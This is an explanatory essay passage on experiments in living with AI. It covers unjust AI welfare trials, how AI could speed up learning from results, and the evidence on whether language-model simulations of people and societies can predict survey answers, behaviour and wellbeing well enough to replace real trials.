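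Suppose a poor town can't afford enough staff, so it lets a company test an AI system that decides who receives welfare payments. Claimants may be afraid to complain, which makes the results look better than they are. The company chooses what to test and has no interest in testing a simpler system that would earn it less. If claimants do complain, officials elsewhere may give their reports less weight than the company's. The claimants also bear the risk and can't refuse it without losing their income. A richer town would probably have avoided several of these problems because its residents could afford lawyers.

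Unequal access to AI could make this pattern common. Communities with good AI could analyse everyone's results and choose what to copy, while communities without it supplied the data. Barrett and Buchanan want societies to remedy the injustices that make experiments unreliable, rather than give up experimenting. Societies can do this before they agree on what perfect justice requires. The town could protect people who complain, give claimants a say in what the company tests, and let them choose a human official instead.

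### Getting better at experimenting

Barrett argues that people choosing between reforms should ask how each would affect their ability to make further improvements. He calls an institution "progressive" if it is good at getting better. Suppose one reform raises justice by 10 points at once and by 1 more each decade, while another raises it by 5 at once and by 2 more each decade. The second catches up after 50 years, but its cumulative benefit does not match the first's until year 100. People who care about the long term may prefer the second. People who are suffering now have a strong case for the first, and Barrett accepts that the short term should sometimes win.

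A society becomes more progressive in this sense when it monitors its experiments, remembers the results of past ones, and can drop failures while keeping successes. Barrett compares two ways of doing this. In an experimental democracy, citizens vote on a reform, watch its effects and vote again on whether to keep it. In a polycentric system, several authorities try different reforms at once. He regards the difference as one of emphasis, since most supporters of each approach want some of the other. The polycentric approach has an important advantage when technology is changing quickly, because if a whole country adopts an AI system and life improves, voters can't tell whether the system or another change that year caused the improvement.

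Barrett argues that people can recognise particular obstacles to improvement, such as the tendency of institutions to change in ways that favour the rich, even if nobody can know what a perfectly progressive society would look like. During rapid change, one obstacle would be that communities can't afford to wait. Suppose 45 of 50 communities grow by 20 per cent a year with AI, and five grow by 2 per cent without it. After 20 years, the 45 could raise the other five to their own level by giving up about a tenth of their income. That is expensive, but it would also make the comparison more accurate, because if the five were poor, nobody could tell whether their children were worse off for lack of AI or for lack of money.

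The 45 communities might refuse to pay, and paying would give them influence over the five. An independent fund with a fixed term would reduce that influence. Residents should still be free to vote to adopt AI before the term ends, because paying for information doesn't give the other communities a right to keep anyone as a comparison group.

### What AI could and could not speed up

People must wait for a practice to have its effects, and then for someone to measure and report them. AI could greatly shorten the second wait. It could read local records as they appear, translate a report from Korean into Portuguese the same day, and find the communities whose circumstances are most like one's own. Suppose measurement and publication now take five years, and AI cut that to almost nothing. The total wait would fall from five and a half years to about six months for a practice whose effects appear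 within six months, but only from 23 years to about 18 for one whose effects take 18 years to appear.

People may not try an unusual way of life if software constantly measures them and records every failure. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to know a great deal about their surroundings and admit that much of this information is personal. Communities should therefore be able to share results without exposing individuals.

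AI is also limited in how quickly it can change what people value. MacAskill once suggested that humanity might spend 10,000 years debating moral questions before making irreversible decisions. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, has the impression that people in the field now take seriously the idea that AI could cut this to weeks or months. He objects that AI can speed up learning (forming more accurate beliefs) but not "becoming" (changing one's values). Forethought similarly suggests that an argument that would persuade someone after very long reflection may have no effect on them today, and gives the example of someone trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

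Researchers could look for early signs of slow effects. If children who speak well at three usually do well at 25, a community could learn something about its nurseries without waiting 22 years. But researchers can establish such a link only from children who have already grown up, and it may not hold for children who learned to talk largely from machines, who might speak well at three but struggle with friendship at 15. Slowing the arrival of new options would give researchers more time to find out. Forethought argued in October 2026 that the United States could probably slow its AI research and keep its advantage over China, because that advantage is about nine times as much computing power, not a lead of a few months. Without a slowdown, AI tutors will have changed many times by the time the first children to grow up with them reach adulthood. Researchers might avoid the wait if they can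 learn enough from simulated childhoods.

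## Could simulated societies replace real experiments?

No adult has yet grown up with an AI tutor as their main teacher, but researchers could quickly simulate thousands of such childhoods. If the simulations were accurate enough, a community could learn how the tutors affect people without waiting 18 years or putting any children at risk. The researcher Jacy Anthis told Stanford University (2025) that because society is changing so fast, social scientists need simulations "that can keep pace". So far, simulations are fairly good at predicting some of what people will say and less reliable at predicting what they will do, and there is little reason to trust them on whether a new way of life is good.

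### How to build one

Instead of using equations, as Tomašev and colleagues did, researchers can have a language model play each person, or agent, and answer in words. Suppose researchers want to simulate a village of 200 families where AI tutors teach the children for most of the day. They need five things:

1. A profile of each villager. *S²-MAS* (2026) describes each household with 36 facts drawn from real survey data, but many simulations use little more than age, sex, race and politics.
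2. A memory. The program stores what has happened to each agent and adds it to the model's instructions whenever that agent has to act. Some agents also summarise their memories and make plans.
3. Rules of interaction, which determine who meets whom and what they hear about one another.
4. An environment, such as the school's hours, what the tutors can do, and what happens if a child skips a lesson.
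5. An outcome measure, such as test scores, friendships or answers to an interview.

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes an early simulated society, a town of 25 agents. After two simulated days, the researchers asked each agent which of the others it had heard of, and found that the share of pairs who knew of each other had risen from 17 to 74 per cent. Simulations have since grown much larger. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) mentions one that tested a universal basic income on more than 10,000 agents.

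A simulated childhood would have to run for much longer than two days. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warned that agents' memories work less well in long simulations and their behaviour may become uniform. Today's models have much better memories, but nobody has shown that they can simulate 18 years of a person's life accurately.

### A thousand interviewed Americans

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 real adults. An AI interviewer asked each person about their life and opinions for about two hours. Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and did so again two weeks later. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, told it to imitate that person, and asked it the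 survey questions. They have since revised the study using newer models.

People do not always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues compared the simulations with people's own consistency. Participants repeated their earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Simulations based on the interviews matched the real person's answers 69.4 per cent of the time. Adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised this to 72.8 per cent, or 92 per cent of the human figure. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the original version of the study gave 85 per cent on this relative measure.

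These relative scores are easy to misread, because someone who knew nothing about the participants and always guessed the most common answer would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, and so would score 75 per cent. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that 59.3 per cent and the participants' own consistency, 79.5 per cent, a simulation closes. The best simulations were right 72.8 per cent of the time, which closes about two-thirds of the gap and is still impressive. Simulations based only on demographic facts closed about 5 per cent of it.

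### What people will say

A language model may have been trained on the results of any published survey, so researchers need to test it on questions that nobody has answered yet. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ran such a test on an annual survey in and around Baltimore. They simulated 1,271 people who had taken part in 2025, publicly registered predictions for 22 new questions, and then compared them with the answers of 1,161 residents in 2026. The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. It was better at predicting which questions would divide city residents from those in the surrounding county, with a correlation of 0.88. But some individual predictions were far off. For example, the simulation predicted that 64 per cent of residents would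 have had a window open in the past day, and the true figure was 37.5 per cent.

Peng and colleagues got much worse results when they tried to predict individuals. They built a "digital twin" of each person from that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation between person and twin was only 0.20. The twins' answers were no closer to the real ones than answers simulated from demographics alone. Even the twins' estimates of the average answer were about as inaccurate as estimates from a sample of ten real people.

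Part of the disagreement with Park's original study comes from what each team correlated. Peng and colleagues explain that Park's team correlated each person's answers across questions, while their own team correlated different people's answers to each question. A simulation can do well on the first measure by predicting that nearly everyone likes holidays more than taxes, but to do well on the second, it must predict who likes taxes least. Park and colleagues' revised simulations do capture something individual, since they agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with a simulation given no personal information 64 per cent of the time.

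*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found simulated surveys poor at estimating the public mood, especially among Republicans and Black adults. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) reports that a simulated poll came within 2.1 points of a real one on approval of President Trump, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Using 5,000 agents instead of 500 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, presumably because all the agents shared the same model's mistakes. The researchers' company sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but Pew also found simulated surveys inaccurate.

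A simulation could help the village school's founders guess which objections parents will raise most often, and perhaps whether poorer families will worry more than richer ones. They should not rely on it to predict an exact approval rate among parents, such as 62 per cent.

### What people will do

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues simulated 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. In a commentary on the published study, the economist Steve Bickley points out that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A simulation like this can therefore help someone choose between two messages, but it may not show whether either would have enough effect to be worth sending.

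These experiments mostly measured how people answered questions after reading something. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which favours the technique, notes that the predictions correlated poorly with the results of field experiments, in which researchers observe people in ordinary life. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, did better, correctly predicting 78 per cent of outcomes in 276 economics field experiments. But their method was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, the subjects most relevant to moral learning.

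Simulations are also less reliable when the effect of one change depends on another. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which a language model reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of these interactions. Barrett argues for real trials largely because institutions interact, so this is a serious weakness. For example, AI tutors might be good for children in a village with a lively playground and bad for them in one without.

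A simulated village whose inhabitants answer questions much as real villagers do may still be a poor guide to how real villagers would respond to a change. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), models that matched people's answers about climate change equally well differed greatly in how accurately they predicted what would change those answers. Choosing the instructions that produced the most realistic answers made these predictions worse.

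The differences between simulated and real people grow when groups interact over time. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested language models on games economists have often run with people. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much to put into a common pool. People usually start by contributing about half of what they have, then give less. Eight of 11 models started near the human level, but none was near it by the tenth round, and seven of them contributed more over time. People also contribute more when they can pay to punish free riders, but four of nine models contributed less when given that option. These models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the best current ones may do better. However, Park and colleagues used a much stronger model, and its predictions of how individuals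 would play games for real money were no better than guessing the average.

The village's parents might say they would limit the tutor to three hours a day, but then let it run until dinner because they were tired. A simulation might suggest this, but the founders would learn more from watching 20 families for a month.

### The network experiment with agents

He, Kuhlman and Deng gave language-model agents the search task that Mason and Watts had once given to people (*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, July 2026). Sixteen agents searched a map of about 10,000 squares for the highest payoff. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose a square and could see all the earlier choices and payoffs of its three neighbours in the network. The study used the same eight networks as the original experiment, some of which let information reach everyone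 in fewer steps than others.

People had earned more in the faster networks, but the agents at first showed no clear difference between networks. This was because the agents began on the square at the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so they had nothing to learn from one another. The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first square at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100, and the agents now did better in the faster networks too, although the best and worst networks differed by less than 3 points.

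| | Choices close to a neighbour's previous one | Average distance between players, first round | Average distance, last round | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 43 squares | 10 squares | 0.69 |
| Agents, original instructions | 77% | almost 0 | 2–3 squares | 0.25 |
| Agents told to start at random | 86% | at least 42 squares | 2–3 squares | 0.42 |

The agents copied more than people did, and their copying was less closely linked to success. Even with random starts, they found a payoff of at least 99 in only 62 to 76 per cent of games, depending on the map's difficulty. Simple statistical search programs did so in 91 to 99 per cent.

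He and colleagues tested one language model, and they could not directly compare the agents' payoffs with people's because their maps differed from the originals. But if someone used such agents to decide how closely communities should be connected, the original instructions would lead them to conclude that it hardly matters, while adding one sentence would lead them to conclude that faster communication helps. No theory of social learning determines which instructions are right, and the real participants spread out without being told to.

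### Would it be a good childhood?

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes between forecasting and measurement. An election forecast predicts a ballot count that will eventually exist, so it is fine to use a model. It is much harder to say what a poll measures when it reports how people would vote today. Researchers can eventually check a simulation's prediction that the village's children will read well at ten, and use the result to improve the simulation. But nobody can check a simulated adult's report of a happy childhood until real children have grown up with the tutors.

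Even then, the tutors may have shaped the standard by which those adults judge their childhood, as with Paul's transformative experiences. A simulated adult's approval may also not match what any real adult would think.

A simulation could still help people think about the question. If it predicts that the children will rarely settle a quarrel without the tutor's help, parents can consider whether they would mind, and some might decide they care about this more than reading scores. A language model can draw on far more material than the author of a thought experiment, so its simulation may include something the founders missed. The parents must still judge the predicted outcome without having lived with it.

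### Is the answer already in the model?

A language model learns about human values from text, and nearly all of that text comes from people who never tried the way of life in question. If researchers ask the model whether a new way of life is good, they may get a sophisticated version of what people already believed. That would be circular, because the community wanted a trial to test those beliefs. For example, a model trained only on what kibbutz educators wrote before 1950 would probably have simulated children who slept soundly in the children's house.

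One reply is that people also have to judge new things by what they already know. Past writing contains a lot about loneliness, boredom and friendship, and a model could combine it to reach a conclusion nobody has written down. The Baltimore predictions can't have come from remembered results, because the results did not exist yet. But the new questions were about familiar lives, so the predictions do not show that the model could predict how people would feel about a life nobody has lived.

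Bin Tareaf tested more directly whether models can depart from a familiar pattern of behavior. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People still often refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who refused got 40 points, which made it sensible to refuse anything less. Only one of 12 models did so reliably, and it was the only one trained to reason at length before answering. Another model refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, a cutoff close to the one people use in the ordinary game. A third model accepted 10 points every time, although refusing would have given it 40.

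Better reasoning will probably fix this. But the instructions told the models what each choice was worth, so they only had to work out the best response. With a new kind of childhood, people want to find out what it is worth. Better reasoning would help a model work out more of the consequences, and people could judge some of those in advance. It would not supply the reactions of people who had lived with the consequences, which led the kibbutz parents to change their minds.

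Researchers could measure how serious the problem is by training models only on text written before a certain date, then asking them to predict the results of later social experiments. If a model trained on nothing written after 1950 correctly predicted why communal sleeping would fail, the objection would be much weaker.

### Too few unusual people

Simulated people are usually too much alike. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had hundreds of agents in networks play a repeated game in which each could cooperate with its neighbours or exploit them. Of nine models, they chose the one that came closest to the human results. Overall cooperation fell and then levelled off, much as it had among people. But in one network, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.17 among people and 0.07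 among agents. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done.

A simulation with too little variety can hide harm to a minority. Suppose a tutored child becomes seriously lonely if her need for company is at least two standard deviations above average. If children's needs follow a bell curve, about 23 children in 1,000 will be lonely. In Park and colleagues' study, answers from simulations based on demographics had 70 per cent of the standard deviation of human answers. A simulation with that little variety would show only about two lonely children in 1,000, so its designers might reasonably call the school safe.

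Better information helps. When Park and colleagues added interviews and survey answers, the figure rose to 87 per cent, which in the example would reveal about 11 of the 23 lonely children. Researchers can also add variety artificially. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of their agents with ones that chose at random, and the simulation followed some of the ups and downs in human cooperation more closely, but it still did not reproduce how people made their decisions. A mother who takes her daughter out of the village school does so because she has noticed something, and an agent that refuses to cooperate at random has no such reason.

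Mill relied on a few people to improve on custom. These people are the hardest to simulate from averages, so the members of a simulated society may also invent fewer ways of life than real people would.

### Could somebody be living in the simulation?

Researchers often recommend simulations for studies that would be too harmful to run on people. Peng and colleagues mention that language models can simulate harmful situations "without ethical risk", and *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* suggests using them for studies unsuitable for human participants. This is sensible if the agents feel nothing. But a simulation detailed enough to show what a new kind of childhood is like for the child might reproduce whatever in a child's mind produces loneliness. If experience depends on how a mind works, and not on what it is made of, the researchers would then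 have given somebody a lonely childhood. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computer "mind crime".

The philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program is not enough to produce a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. If he was right, a perfect simulation would be an ideal replacement for a real experiment, since it would predict everything a lonely child would say and do without any child being lonely. But the simulated child would behave the same way if he was wrong, so researchers could not tell from its behavior whether he was right.

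Researchers can often predict misery without reproducing it by using a cruder model, such as a statistical link between hours spent alone at age five and depression at 15. But such links may not hold in an unfamiliar way of life, so researchers may have to reproduce more of a child's mind to predict how that life will affect her. The moral risk of reproducing misery is therefore likely to be greatest for unfamiliar ways of life, where a simulation would be most useful.

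Present simulations are probably a long way from this. In He and colleagues' experiment, each agent's turn was a separate request to the model, which received the history of the game as text and kept nothing afterwards. It is hard to see how such an agent could live through 15 rounds in the way a child lives through 15 years. But nobody has a reliable test for experience in AI systems, and a small risk can matter when it is easy to run many copies. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that detailed simulated children can suffer, and someone simulated 100,000 miserable childhoods, the expected number involving actual suffering would be 100. A school trial with 50 children, whose parents could take them out at any time, might do much less harm.

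If researchers take that chance seriously, they should treat the simulated children as research subjects. They would have to limit how badly the children's lives could go, appoint somebody to speak for them, and decide what to do when the study ends, since switching the children off might wrong them. Barrett's rule against imposing severe risks on people who have not accepted them would apply too. The simulation would then be an experiment in living that might be much faster than one in a real village, but its subjects would still face the risks.

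### Screening options before a real trial

Communities can use simulations to decide which real trials to run. Suppose there are 40 designs for a school with AI tutors, of which four are good, and only five villages are willing to spend years testing one. If they choose at random, they will test an average of 0.5 good designs. Suppose a simulation then passes 80 per cent of the good designs and 40 per cent of the bad ones. About 18 designs remain, including about three good ones, and five villages choosing at random from these will test an average of about 0.9 good designs. Even this rather poor simulation nearly doubles the expected number of good designs tested and spares some children a bad school.

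The simulation will also rule out some good designs, probably the least familiar ones, and nobody will discover the mistake unless someone tries them. One of the five villages should therefore test a ruled-out design, if the village is willing and the design's predicted faults are not dangerous.

Simulations can also improve real trials. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that lets researchers try out an experiment on 50 simulated participants and fix its design before they recruit real ones. Bafna and colleagues suggest using simulations to choose which questions to include in a survey.

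van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways to combine a model's predictions with real answers to get more precise results. In a simple version, the school's founders ask 200 randomly chosen parents in the region whether they would enrol a child, and 60 per cent say yes. A simulation of the same 200 parents predicts 72 per cent, so it is 12 points too high. If it predicts 70 per cent for all 20,000 parents in the region, the corrected estimate is 58 per cent. This method uses the simulation without trusting it, but it needs real people who can answer the question, and nobody can yet answer as an adult whom AI tutors brought up.

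When a village does open such a school, researchers could register the simulation's predictions beforehand, as Bafna and colleagues did. If the children have half as many friends at age five as the simulation predicted, their parents will learn about a possible problem 13 years before the children grow up, and will have good reason to doubt the simulation's predictions for age 15.
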